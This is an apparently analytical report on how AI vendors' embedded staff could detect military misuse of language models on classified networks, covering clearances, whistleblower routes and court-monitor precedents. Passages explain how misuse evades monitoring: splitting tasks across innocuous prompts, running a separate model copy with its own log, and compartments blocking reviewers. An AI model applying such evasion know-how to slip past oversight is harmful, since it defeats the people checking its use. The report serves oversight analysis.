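A vendor is unlikely to see everything on a classified network, so the share of traffic its reviewers can see matters as much as how many reviewers it has. The table keeps the same classifier and five reviewers, and assumes misuse is spread evenly across the traffic.

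| Share of traffic reviewers may see | Flags in view per day | Flags they read | Real cases they meet per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,008 | 800 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 806 | 800 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 504 | 504 | 4 |
| 10% | 101 | 101 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.08 |

Losing access to the first fifth of the traffic doesn't reduce what the reviewers find, because they could not have read those flags anyway. Below 80 percent access, what they find falls in proportion to access, and hiring more people no longer helps. At 10 percent, one reviewer could clear all the flags and the other four would have nothing to do. A company in that position should negotiate for more access rather than recruit.

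Misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly, though. Customers are most likely to close their most sensitive work to outsiders, and some of the worst misuse could be there. Suppose reviewers are allowed to see 95 percent of traffic, but 9 of the 10 daily misuses fall in the other 5 percent. They would find about two real cases every three days, compared with about 19 under full access. The company could truthfully announce that its staff monitor 95 percent of use, but that figure would mean little unless the company also said who chose the excluded 5 percent and why.

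### Why a prompt rarely shows its purpose

Reviewers often could not recognise a misuse from the text alone, although the example so far has assumed that they can do so in three minutes. A prompt might ask which phones in a file were within 200 metres of a given point between two and five o'clock, and where those phones are kept overnight. It could come from an analyst tracing arms smugglers abroad, an officer looking for whoever planted a bomb outside an American base, or the analyst who wants the names of protesters. A classifier that reads only the words would have to give all three nearly the same score.

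The cases differ in whose phones they are, who authorised the search and how the answer will be used. The file may hold only device numbers and coordinates. A reviewer who looks up the coordinates will find an American city, which is a strong clue, but some searches in American cities are lawful and authorised. The authorisation, if there is one, is in a legal office's files, and the answer has not been used yet. Some contract terms, such as OpenAI's ban on intentional surveillance, are even harder to check because they depend on the user's state of mind.

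The design of these tools removes still more context. If the language model is a small part of an application, ordinary code may sort the phones by owner or nationality before the model receives anything. An agent may also split the job so that one prompt cleans up a table, another merges two lists and a third drafts a summary. Each prompt on its own looks like office work. To recognize a search for protesters, a reviewer would need to see all the steps in order, which requires the platform's log as well as the model's.

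Red lines on weapons have a similar problem, because the forbidden act comes after the model's output. If two units sent identical requests for a ranked list of targets, the model's log would be the same for both, even if an officer checked each entry in one unit and the other sent the list straight to a drone.

Outputs are sometimes more revealing than prompts. Anthropic told the Pentagon that using Claude for mass surveillance might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, a question about smugglers could look innocent while the answer contained many Americans' names. A program could count those names and flag the answer, but it would also flag much legitimate work that happens to mention Americans.

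The best reason to put a person on site is context. A remote reviewer has only the text, whereas an engineer at the headquarters may know what the tool was for and can ask the unit why it loaded a file from Ohio. Asking takes time, though. If the five reviewers had to follow up one flag in twenty with a half-hour inquiry, they would get through about 530 flags a day instead of 800 and see about four real cases instead of six. They would recognise more of the cases they saw, so the inquiries could still be worthwhile. The inquiries also depend on the unit answering truthfully, and it has no evident duty to answer vendor staff at all.

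### Programmes approved at the top

The arithmetic applies to rare misuse by scattered individuals, in traffic that reviewers can at least partly see. A programme that senior officials have approved and placed in a compartment could involve far more use of the model. Suppose it sends 50,000 prompts a day, one in twenty of the total. If reviewers could see that traffic, they would hardly need a classifier, since a random sample of 800 prompts would include about 40 from the programme on the first day. But if the officials run the programme on a separate copy of the model with its own log, the reviewers will find none of those prompts. Adding a hundred more reviewers wouldn't help unless the officials let someone into the compartment.

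Giving a vendor's employee access to the network might not be enough to detect misuse. The example assumes that a reviewer can identify misuse by reading each prompt carefully. If the contract allows any lawful use and lawyers have approved the programme, she would normally mark a flagged prompt as a false alarm, so she could follow her instructions exactly and never record any misuse.

A vendor might still notice the programme from outside. If the vendor charges by volume, its invoices could show that some part of the Pentagon had begun sending 50,000 more prompts a day, but not what the prompts were about.

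## What do clearances and compartments stop vendor staff from seeing and saying?

An engineer from an AI company may need four approvals before she can look at classified work, and the government makes the final decision on each. The same rules determine whom she may tell what she sees. If she notices misuse but cannot lawfully describe it to anyone able to act, she cannot get past the third of the five steps.

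### Four approvals

An AI company needs a facility clearance before any of its staff can see classified material. Under the contractor security rules (32 CFR Part 117), a government contracting office or an already cleared company must sponsor the application, and the company must need the information for a legitimate government purpose. A company that only wanted to check on its model would have to persuade the government that the checking served such a purpose.

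The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then examines the company's ownership, foreign ties and record. It spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Paperwork causes some delays. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, reported in 2024 that DCSA was rejecting 70 percent of sponsorship packages for new and upgraded facility clearances.

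DCSA also clears the individual. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that a contractor's first top-secret clearance now takes an average of 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A secret clearance takes 197 days. Older official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, which uses that method, gives government-wide times of 205 days for top secret and 92 for secret. All these figures deserve some caution because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has pointed to repeated problems with agencies' timing data (GAO). DCSA's pending investigations have also grown, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

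A person who already has a clearance can transfer it within the Pentagon in about two days, which explains why OpenAI sought people with one in its job advert. A company cannot avoid the wait by clearing twenty safety researchers in case a command needs one, because the rules limit requests to the minimum number of people the work requires and forbid building up a "cache" of cleared employees. The government can grant foreign citizens limited access only in rare cases, and never to top-secret or intelligence information. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the person who best understands how a model misbehaves may be one of them.

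The third approval is need-to-know, which, unlike the others, nobody applies for. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the classification rules for the executive branch. It is published by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification. Under the order, a person may have access only with a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. They must need it to help with a lawful and authorised governmental function. Installing a search tool for a command clearly qualifies. Checking the command's searches against a company's red lines serves the company's own purpose, unless the contract makes it part of the work.

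A command could apply the need-to-know rule in good faith and still keep an engineer from seeing any misuse. If she has to fix a slow search, officers can give her invented names and coordinates to test it on. She can do the job without reading real queries, so under the rule she has no need to see them.

Compartments require a fourth approval. The two main types are sensitive compartmented information, which protects intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes, many of which are military. Even a top-secret clearance does not give access to either. The official who controls access to the compartment decides who gets in, and the published clearance times do not cover this step. Only the President or a handful of senior officials, including the defense secretary, can create a special access programme, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small.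 For extraordinarily sensitive programmes, an agency head may limit ISOO's access to its director. A vendor's engineer would probably not get in more easily than the government's own classification supervisors, unless the programme needed her to make something work.

The existence of some programmes is secret. An engineer outside the compartment might therefore not know that there is something she can't see, and her company could not tell what share of the model's use its staff were able to notice.

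### How the Pentagon can take access back

The Pentagon can revoke the clearances it grants, and the courts give people who lose them little help. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy facility that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, citing past convictions and a drinking problem, and dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court held that the board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan deserved a clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that it is up to the executive branch to predict whether a person can be trusted with secrets, unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

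Egan was a federal employee, but courts have extended the reasoning in his case to contractors. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), a federal appeals court declined to review a decision that kept a Boeing employee out of the Air Force One programme. A court may still hear a constitutional claim, but the engineer would then have to prove why officials acted, possibly with evidence the government will not let her use.

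An engineer who is losing her eligibility for a clearance would get some procedural protection inside the executive branch. For federal employees, a statute in GovInfo calls for reasons and a chance to respond, but lets agency heads end access if national security requires it. A 1960 executive order usually gives contractors' employees a written statement of reasons and a hearing. But a command that finds an engineer inconvenient seldom has to revoke her eligibility. It can say that her task is finished and take her off the access list, which leaves her clearance intact.

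Companies have done somewhat better in court. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although Anthropic lost its parallel case in Washington the next month. Anthropic could point to public posts by the President and the defense secretary, but an engineer who lost access after an awkward conversation in a secure room would have no comparable evidence to show a judge.

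The prospect of losing access probably deters vendor staff more than actual withdrawals do. A cleared engineer's salary and next job depend on keeping her clearance, and her company's contract depends on having cleared staff. Both can see the risk in asking too many questions without an explicit threat.

### What she may tell her own company

Before she sees any classified information, the engineer signs Standard Form 312, the classified information nondisclosure agreement. She promises to share classified information only with people the government has authorised to receive it. The agreement lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing. Because it is between her and the government, her employer cannot waive it, and her manager's position in the company does not entitle him to know what a unit is doing with the model.

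The contractor rules do allow her to talk to colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, if the disclosure is necessary for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract". A cleared engineer who maintains OpenAI's blocking rules would have a good claim to hear about searches that got past them. A vice-president deciding whether the company should pull out would have a weaker claim, because that decision isn't obviously part of fulfilling the contract. A contract could remove the doubt by giving named company reviewers the task of checking how customers use the model, but the OpenAI terms available to read don't do this.

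The people with the most power to act may be the hardest to inform. A cleared company must have at least one senior official with a clearance and authority over the facility's operations, but its board can exclude other executives from classified information. The board must then affirm that the excluded executive holds no position from which to "adversely affect" the company's performance of classified contracts. This conflicts with the idea of a chief executive as the last check on misuse, because an executive who could withdraw the model in protest could affect that performance. An excluded executive without that power would be of little use to the engineer.

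Written reports also carry a risk because, under the executive order, facts that are unclassified individually can become classified together if the combination reveals something new. For example, the engineer's field notes might mention that a unit has asked for faster map searches, a connector for a commercial phone-location file and a larger server. Each request might pass as routine product feedback, but together they could reveal a surveillance programme.

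She could probably tell an uncleared chief executive that she has a concern about a customer's use of the model but cannot give the details. The executive could ask the Pentagon, which could reply that it had looked into the concern and found nothing wrong. He could still threaten to withdraw, but he would be risking a large contract over a concern whose details he didn't know.

The rules require the company to report on her. It must run a programme to detect insider threats, and it must pass adverse information about cleared employees to the government. If she works at a government site, the site's security officer gets a copy. If she no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report that and her reason. It must also verify that any classified information in its own custody is used only for a lawful and authorised government purpose, but these rules do not require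 it to check what the government does with its model.

### One concern, followed through each route

Suppose an OpenAI engineer is fixing an error in the anti-smuggling tool at a combatant command. She finds searches in the error log on the movements of forty people with home addresses in Ohio. She has a top-secret clearance but no access to any compartment. The searches might violate surveillance law, or they might breach OpenAI's ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, if the Pentagon has signed that clause. But a court may have authorised the searches on all forty people.

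She could ask the analyst, who may have a good explanation and be free to give it. He may also tell her, perhaps truthfully, that she isn't cleared for the answer. In that case she would learn nothing, and her question would show the unit that she reads the error logs. The unit might then remove her access to them within a week.

The command's lawyer is a better choice if the unit has gone beyond its orders. Pentagon rules on intelligence oversight also call for people in its intelligence units, including contractors, to report questionable activity to a supervisor, a lawyer or an inspector general. A lawyer can hear the full story and tell the unit to stop the same day. But the same lawyer may have approved the searches. If so, the person who reported them will probably be told that the matter has been reviewed, but not what the review considered.

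She might instead treat it as a contract problem and go to the Pentagon official who manages OpenAI's agreement. He would want to know whether the unit intended to surveil Americans, and he would ask the department's lawyers what the clause means. He also may not have access to the unit's work. If he doesn't, she cannot show him the log, and he has to decide based on a description that leaves out the important parts.

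Her cleared manager at OpenAI may hear about it if he has a need to know. If the searches belong to a compartment he can't access, he can't hear the details either. Before she writes anything down, it is worth asking the company's facility security officer how to send a classified report safely. That officer's job is to protect the information, though, and judging whether the search was lawful falls to someone else.

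The Pentagon's inspector general can receive classified complaints and has investigators who can obtain records she will never see. The contractor rules also direct cleared staff to government hotlines, which are meant for reporting "without fear of reprisal" but mainly cover security lapses. An inspector general's inquiry can take months, during which the searches may continue. The defense secretary can also by law block an inquiry that touches intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, although Congress must be told. These limits should matter little if a rogue analyst is running the searches, but they matter a good deal if the secretary approved them.

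Congress is the obvious place to report a problem that goes that high. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a channel to the intelligence committees for an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the committees. That last step can fail, as it did in 2019, when the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both credible and urgent. On Justice Department advice, the acting director of national intelligence kept it from the committees for more than three weeks past the deadline.

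An engineer at a combatant command may not qualify for that channel, which Congress created for complaints like hers. On the military side, it covers four agencies, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and their contractors. OpenAI's exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, meant to guard against surveillance, may therefore leave her without access to it.

She could still approach the armed services committees, which oversee the military more generally. She would have to reach staff with the right access over a secure line, and could not email them the forty names. For the most closely held special access programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees, so a staffer who took her call might not have access to the compartment either.

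Most people in her position would want a lawyer before doing any of this. She can talk to one about the law and her job, but under Standard Form 312 she cannot describe the classified searches unless the government authorises the lawyer to hear about them. A contractor such as OpenAI also may not give classified information to its outside litigators, or file it in court, without the responsible agency's permission. The company cannot take the matter to a different federal agency on its own initiative either. Going to the press with the classified details would risk prosecution, and the company generally needs official review before it can publish even unclassified information about a classified contract.

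### May the government classify its own lawbreaking?

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. The order is still in force. In August 2026 it was the basis for the classification rules described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, and ISOO's list of notices up to early November includes no notice of a replacement.

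The ban is narrow because it depends on why officials classified the information. If an unlawful search for Americans runs on a tool whose methods need protection from foreign spies, officials can keep the search secret to protect those methods. The engineer would have to show that they meant to hide the violation, and she is unlikely to have seen their reasoning.

She may challenge a classification she believes is improper. The order says that authorised holders of the information are "encouraged and expected" to do so, and agencies must provide an impartial review and protect challengers from retribution. If the agency refuses, she can appeal to an interagency panel that includes the Pentagon. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Winning would change only the markings, so she would be free to talk about more of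 the searches, but they could continue.

She should not decide for herself that the classification is void and disclose the information. The order gives her a way to contest the classification, and the nondisclosure agreement still binds her while she does.

### What protects her if she reports

Her nondisclosure agreement does leave room for lawful whistleblowing. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* quotes a clause that must appear in both Standard Form 312 and the separate form for compartmented intelligence. Under the clause, the agreement does not override existing rules on communicating with Congress, reporting to an inspector general or protecting whistleblowers. This keeps the government from using the form to cancel rights she already has but gives her no new ones, so her protection depends on which of three main laws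 covers her.

| Law | What it protects against | Gap for an embedded engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Firing, demotion or other reprisal after a report to Congress, an inspector general, a contract official or a responsible company manager | Written for contractors and grantees; contains an exception for work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence community law (50 U.S.C. 3234) | Similar reprisals against employees of intelligence agencies' contractors | Her employer must be working for an intelligence agency; enforcement is left to the President |
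| Clearance law (50 U.S.C. 3341(j)) | Loss of clearance or access in retaliation for a lawful report | Appeals stay inside the executive branch, and officials can say they had another reason |

The first is the strongest because it can lead to a court case. Before going to court, an employee must complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. But OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction", which federal law defines as something other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Its engineers might first have to argue that the law covers them.

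The law also has an exception that closely fits the situation of embedded staff. A company may not punish an employee just because a Pentagon official asks it to, but it may comply with a binding order that the official has the authority to give. If a commander has the authority to order an embedded OpenAI employee off the site, OpenAI can withdraw her without breaking the law. She would keep her salary, but there would be one fewer person reading the command's logs.

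These laws mostly protect reports of illegality, abuse of authority, gross waste and danger to the public. If the searches are lawful but cross one of OpenAI's red lines, she may have no whistleblower protection for reporting them, even to her own employer. OpenAI describes such staff as additional assurance, but they have the least protection when they enforce limits that only OpenAI has set.

### Mark Klein and the splitter cabinet

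Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T in San Francisco, learned of a secret surveillance programme from the wiring he worked on. In 2002 his managers told him to expect a visitor from the NSA, who would interview a colleague for a special job. The next year, in AT&T's Folsom Street building, he saw a new room, 641A, where only a technician with NSA clearance was to work. Klein was later assigned to the internet equipment in the same building. He found that a cabinet of optical splitters was copying the light signals in major internet cables and sending the copies to room 641A.

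He also had AT&T documents that showed how the splitters were connected and listed equipment for the room, including a machine that could analyse internet traffic at high speed. Colleagues told him of similar installations in other cities. He concluded from this that the NSA was copying everything that passed through the cables, including Americans' email.

Klein retired in 2004. After *The New York Times* revealed warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T. Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, and the courts dismissed the case. In a related suit against the NSA, a federal judge held in 2015 that Klein could not establish from his own knowledge what the room contained or what it was for. By then, documents Edward Snowden leaked and the government's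 own disclosures had confirmed that the NSA was collecting communications from the internet's main cables.

The wiring showed that someone was copying the traffic, so Klein was right about the most important thing. The judge had a point too, because the wiring could not show which messages the NSA kept, whose they were or what legal authority it claimed. An AI engineer might make a similar discovery. If she received a request for a separate copy of the model, a connector to a location database and enough capacity for 50,000 prompts a day, she would know that a large programme was starting, perhaps before anyone had typed a search. To call it illegal or a breach of contract, she would need to know its purpose and authorisation, which a compartment is designed to keep secret.

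She would also have less freedom to speak than Klein did. He had no clearance, and AT&T's wiring documents were company papers rather than classified ones, so he could give them to a lawyer and sign a public statement. An engineer embedded at a command gets closer to the programme than he did, but she has to accept a lifelong duty not to disclose classified information about it.

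## How do court-appointed monitors get access to what they must check?

A monitor is an outsider whom a court order or a settlement places inside an organisation to check that it keeps its commitments. Monitors get access mainly because a company that shuts one out may have to explain itself to a judge, or to prosecutors who are holding suspended charges against it. The engineer who found forty Ohio residents in an error log had no judge or prosecutor to enforce her access, so the unit could have closed the log.

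### Courts and prosecutors

A federal judge can appoint a monitor after a company loses a case or pleads guilty. In civil cases, judges usually rely on Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge hand work to an outsider when no judge has time to do it properly. The monitor then acts as an arm of the court. Under *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, such a monitor must meet ethical standards written for judges and can be removed for the same reasons, such as bias. The ACLU of Southern California's *Order Appointing Katherine Mahoney as Monitor* (2015), a court order from a class action, gives an idea of what a judge has to settle in advance, with separate parts on sampling files, inspecting facilities, the monitor's pay, reports to the court and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and disputes.

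Prosecutors can get a monitor without winning a case. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges against a company and suspend them while it meets set terms, which may include hiring and paying a monitor who reports to the prosecutors. If the company meets the terms, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charges when the agreement ends. A judge has to approve the delay, because defendants have a right to a speedy trial, but has little say over what happens afterwards.

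### The terms of a monitorship

In October 2024 Raytheon admitted that it had fraudulently inflated the cost of Patriot missile units and of support for a surveillance radar. The schemes cost the government more than $111 million. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) with the company requires a monitor for three years and describes the monitor's job in unusual detail.

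Raytheon had to propose three candidates and rank them, and the prosecutors could choose one or ask for more names. No candidate could have worked for the company in the previous two years. Raytheon also promised not to employ the monitor or the monitor's firm until at least three years after the job ended, and not to discuss doing so before then. A monitor who hoped for later work from Raytheon would have a reason to go easy on it. An embedded engineer's employer has the same reason to go easy on its customer from the start, because it wants the next contract.

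The monitor judges whether Raytheon's compliance programme, meaning its rules, training and internal checks against fraud, is well designed and properly carried out. The monitor does not reinvestigate the old fraud and need not look at every line of business.

Within that task, Raytheon must provide "all information, documents, records, facilities, and employees" that the monitor reasonably requests. The monitor can watch procedures at sample sites, interview staff and test the controls. Raytheon may withhold legally privileged material, or material that another law forbids it to share, but it must first try to settle the matter to the monitor's satisfaction. If that fails, the monitor can make Raytheon tell the prosecutors in writing what kind of material it is withholding and on what legal ground. The prosecutors can then demand the material themselves.

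The written notice is useful even when the monitor never gets the document, because someone with the power to question the refusal learns about it. By contrast, when an analyst tells an OpenAI engineer that she isn't cleared for an answer, nobody has to tell anyone outside the unit that the engineer asked.

Raytheon's monitor could take nine months to deliver a first report. The monitor has 60 days to draft a work plan, and the prosecutors settle any dispute over it. The first review must begin within 120 days of the monitor's hiring, and the report is due 150 days after that. Raytheon then has 150 days to carry out the recommendations or, where it objects, to propose another way of achieving the same end. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the first changes might not be in place until the fourteenth month. On that timetable, a monitor at a military command might discover that the command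 kept no proper log of its searches, but would be little help in stopping a search on the day an analyst runs it.

A faster procedure applies if the monitor comes across possible fraud. The monitor normally reports suspicions at once to the company's chief lawyer, its compliance chief or its board's audit committee, but should go straight to the prosecutors if the matter involves senior management, obstruction of justice or a risk to national security. Once the monitor believes that misconduct has occurred, the monitor is to tell only the prosecutors at first. The agreement therefore provides for complaints about the person who would normally receive them, a provision the engineer with the Ohio searches did not have.

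Raytheon must pay for the monitorship and may not charge the cost to its government contracts or retaliate against the monitor. If the company withholds information without good cause, the monitor must tell the prosecutors immediately, and they alone decide whether it has broken the agreement. They could then extend the term by up to a year or revive the charges. Raytheon has agreed not to dispute the facts it has admitted, so its confession would be in evidence from the start of a trial.

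The monitor's power therefore depends on the prosecutors staying interested. They can end the monitorship early if they decide circumstances have changed enough. The public would have trouble judging that decision because the monitor's reports stay confidential unless the parties agree to release them, the prosecutors choose to, or the law requires it.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

Apple had not agreed to a monitor, and it fought the one the court appointed. In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and more than thirty states, proposed a monitor with a ten-year term, according to vLex's *United States v. Apple*. Cote's injunction of 5 September directed the monitor to review Apple's antitrust policies and training. On 16 October she appointed the plaintiffs' candidate,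 Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

Within six days of his appointment, Bromwich asked to interview members of Apple's board. Apple objected that he was supposed to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after the appointment, so there was nothing to assess yet. Bromwich replied that he had understood the judge to want a fast start. He then wrote to the chief executive and the board, urging them to deal with him directly rather than through outside lawyers. His earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and he expected Apple to cooperate as those companies had. But Apple was appealing the judgment and did not want to help him.

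Bromwich's fees made the conflict with Apple worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including an administrative fee, and billed $138,432 for the first two weeks. That equals about 109 hours at his rate, although his team presumably did some of the work. Apple had to pay, but the plaintiffs approved the terms, so Apple's opponents in court were setting its monitor's pay. The Second Circuit called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Bromwich's rate came down to $1,000 an hour after mediation.

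Bromwich's independence also came into question. Cote proposed that he brief her privately at least once a month, but dropped the idea when Apple objected. He later gave a sworn statement to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who filed it with their own arguments against Apple. The appeals court thought this was the opposite of good practice for a monitor, but not reason enough to remove him.

In January 2014 Cote refused to suspend the monitorship or disqualify Bromwich, though she confirmed that Apple's staff could have lawyers present at interviews. On 10 February the appeals court also let him continue, but held the plaintiffs to a narrow reading of his powers. He could judge whether Apple's antitrust programme was suitable and how Apple explained it to employees, but not investigate whether they were obeying antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only on the permitted subjects.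 Cote then gave Apple until 26 February to hand over what he had requested, including documents he had first asked for in October, according to Publishers Weekly's *After Losing Monitor Appeal, Apple Gets a Referee*. In May 2015 the appeals court upheld her refusal to remove him.

Bromwich's requests had therefore gone unmet for about four months, even though he had a court order. Judge Jesse Furman, who agreed with the 2015 ruling, put much of the blame on Apple. Cote had given the company a procedure for objecting within ten days, but Apple had mostly let its complaints accumulate instead.

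Bromwich got the documents in exchange for a narrower role. A monitor with the same limited powers at a military command could check whether analysts had been trained on the limits in OpenAI's contract and whether the training was any good, but could not review their searches to see whether they had followed the training.

Disputes like this are hard to avoid when nobody has written general rules for monitors. *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship* (Root, 2014) argued for clear, enforceable rules on what a monitorship covers, and for a legal privilege to encourage a more formal relationship between the monitor, the company and the government. Veronica Root, a law professor who now publishes as Veronica Root Martinez, concluded in *Constraining Monitors* (2017) that reputation is the main check on monitors themselves, since bar associations are reluctant to police work that is only partly the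 practice of law.

### HSBC's sealed report

HSBC accepted a monitor in December 2012, when it settled money-laundering and sanctions charges for $1.92 billion. Under the five-year deferred prosecution agreement, the Justice Department could prosecute the bank or extend the monitoring if the bank fell short (Malay Mail, 2016). The government chose Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, as the monitor.

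The HSBC monitor's first findings rested on information from the bank that he had not yet verified, according to the South China Morning Post. He later looked beyond the bank's own account. Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC monitor cites management resistance amidst progress* describes a summary of his 1,000-page report, in which he found that senior managers in an American unit had obstructed an internal review of customer checks in 2014. He complained of "combativeness, overblown complaints about factual inaccuracy, and a basic lack of co-operativeness". Their resistance had made the final audit more favourable to the business, which someone who saw only that audit could not have known.

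Foreign law can also limit what a monitor is able to see. HSBC has operated in dozens of countries, and some of them restrict what a bank may tell outsiders about its customers. Swiss law, for example, makes it a crime for bank staff to disclose customers' information without authority, and a settlement with American prosecutors cannot override that. Raytheon's agreement likewise makes its monitor's access subject to data-protection law. Cherkasky's reports would be the best evidence of how much these laws limited his access at HSBC, but the public cannot read them.

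John Gleeson, the trial judge, approved HSBC's agreement with the government in 2013 on condition that the parties keep him informed, and he received Cherkasky's January 2015 report under seal. Hubert Dean Moore, a member of the public, asked him to release it. The bank and the government objected, but Gleeson sided with Moore in January 2016. According to Roth (2016), he reasoned that he had a duty to oversee HSBC's compliance while the criminal case was open and needed the report to do so. That made the report a judicial document, which the public has a right to see.

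The appeals court reversed Gleeson on 12 July 2017. It held that a judge has no authority to supervise how the parties carry out a deferred prosecution agreement unless someone shows impropriety, according to the summary in *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur, 2017). Gleeson therefore did not need the report for any judicial task, and it stayed sealed. The court also held that judges should presume that prosecutors are acting properly (Justia, *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, 2017).

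The presumption is difficult to challenge from outside. A member of the public who suspects that prosecutors are being too lenient would want to read the monitor's report, but may need evidence of impropriety before a judge will get involved. Apple's case was more open because its monitor worked for the court. Bromwich (2015) put a non-confidential version of his findings on the public docket in a 144-page filing, *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*. *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (Martinez, 2023) considers how much the public should learn when a monitorship is over.

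### ZTE's court-appointed monitor

The dispute at ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, began over whom the monitor would work for. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. ZTE and the Justice Department had already agreed on a monitor, but Ed Kinkeade, a federal judge in Texas, rejected their choice and appointed James Stanton, a former state judge, as an officer of the court. Kinkeade also removed the Justice Department's role in reviewing the monitor's work plan (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017).

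Kinkeade gave no reason for changing the agreement, according to NYU's *Judicial Scrutiny of Corporate Monitors* (2017). Stanton's law firm concentrated on civil litigation, not export controls. A monitor can get plenty of authority from a judge and still lack the expertise to know what to ask for, whereas an embedded AI engineer has the expertise but little authority.

In June 2018 the Commerce Department appointed a second monitor for ZTE, with wider powers than Stanton, under a $1.4 billion settlement that lifted a ban on the company's trade with American suppliers. On 3 October Kinkeade ruled that ZTE had violated its probation (Tomás, *US judge says ZTE violated the terms of a previous probation*, 2018). He extended Stanton's term by two years, to March 2022, and expanded his powers to match those of the Commerce Department's monitor (Caixin Global, *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance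 Monitor's Term to 2022*, 2018). Kinkeade could strengthen the monitor's role because ZTE had pleaded guilty and then broken its probation, whereas Apple's resistance had ended with a narrower role for its monitor.

Kinkeade let ZTE's probation end on schedule on 22 March 2022. Torres (2022), in *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*, called the monitorship the largest criminal one in American history. The public still could not see all of the records, and three months later Dow Jones and Reuters asked the court to unseal some of them, according to *United States v. ZTE Corporation*, a case page from the press-freedom group RCFP.

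### Monitors where the work is secret

Raytheon, which handles military secrets, and its parent, RTX, ended up with four monitorships, according to Jaeger's *RTX and Raytheon*. In one of two deferred prosecution agreements, which covered bribes in Qatar and false statements on an arms-export licence, the US Department of Justice (2024) made the monitor's access subject to national-security law. Neither agreement lists a security clearance among the monitor's qualifications.

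A monitor who needed a classified contract file would have to hold a clearance and show a need to know, like anyone else. Showing a need to know should be easier for a monitor than for an AI company's engineer, because the government itself has ordered the checking. A cleared member of the monitor's team could also read files that the monitor could not. The issue may not come up often, since much of what these monitors check, such as pricing procedures, training records and payments to middlemen, need not be classified. But an engineer looking for misuse of a model on a classified network would need the classified records.

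The Qatar case also shows why a monitor needs to test what the company reports. Raytheon's procedure for disclosing payments on arms exports relied on employees to report the payments. Four employees who had taken repeated training in the rules hid the bribes. The company falsely certified in 2013 that there were no payments to report, and did not correct this before the licence ended in about October 2023.

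In August 2024, RTX settled State Department civil charges over its export controls for $200 million. The settlement, attached to RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024), requires a special compliance officer whom the department approves and who has not worked for RTX in the past five years. The officer has "full and complete access" to staff, records, facilities and technical information related to RTX's controlled exports, except legally privileged material. The officer reports to RTX's chief executive and the State Department every six months, and may raise any export problem directly with either.

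After two years RTX may ask the State Department to approve one of its own employees for the post. That employee would depend on RTX for a salary, but would still have the right of access and report directly to the department. RTX would also gain nothing by leaving the post empty, because the settlement is extended to make up for the gap if there is no approved successor within 45 days of an officer's removal. A command that sends an inconvenient engineer home faces no comparable penalty.

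The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can let a foreign investment proceed on security conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive data. The GAO reported that the number of these agreements nearly quadrupled in a decade and that two agencies do most of the monitoring. Under CFIUS guidance, designated compliance staff inside the company must be available to meet the government without their colleagues present. They must also act in what they reasonably believe to be the national-security interest and report any conflict with their other duties in the company.

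The committee can also bring in outside firms as monitors, often for their technical skills. Cook, Levesque and Shahid argue in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* that a main advantage of such monitors is their continuing presence in the company. All three work for Ankura, a consulting firm that sells this kind of service, but the point is plausible. What a third-party monitor may inspect, and whether the job needs a clearance, depends on the agreement, and few agreements are public.

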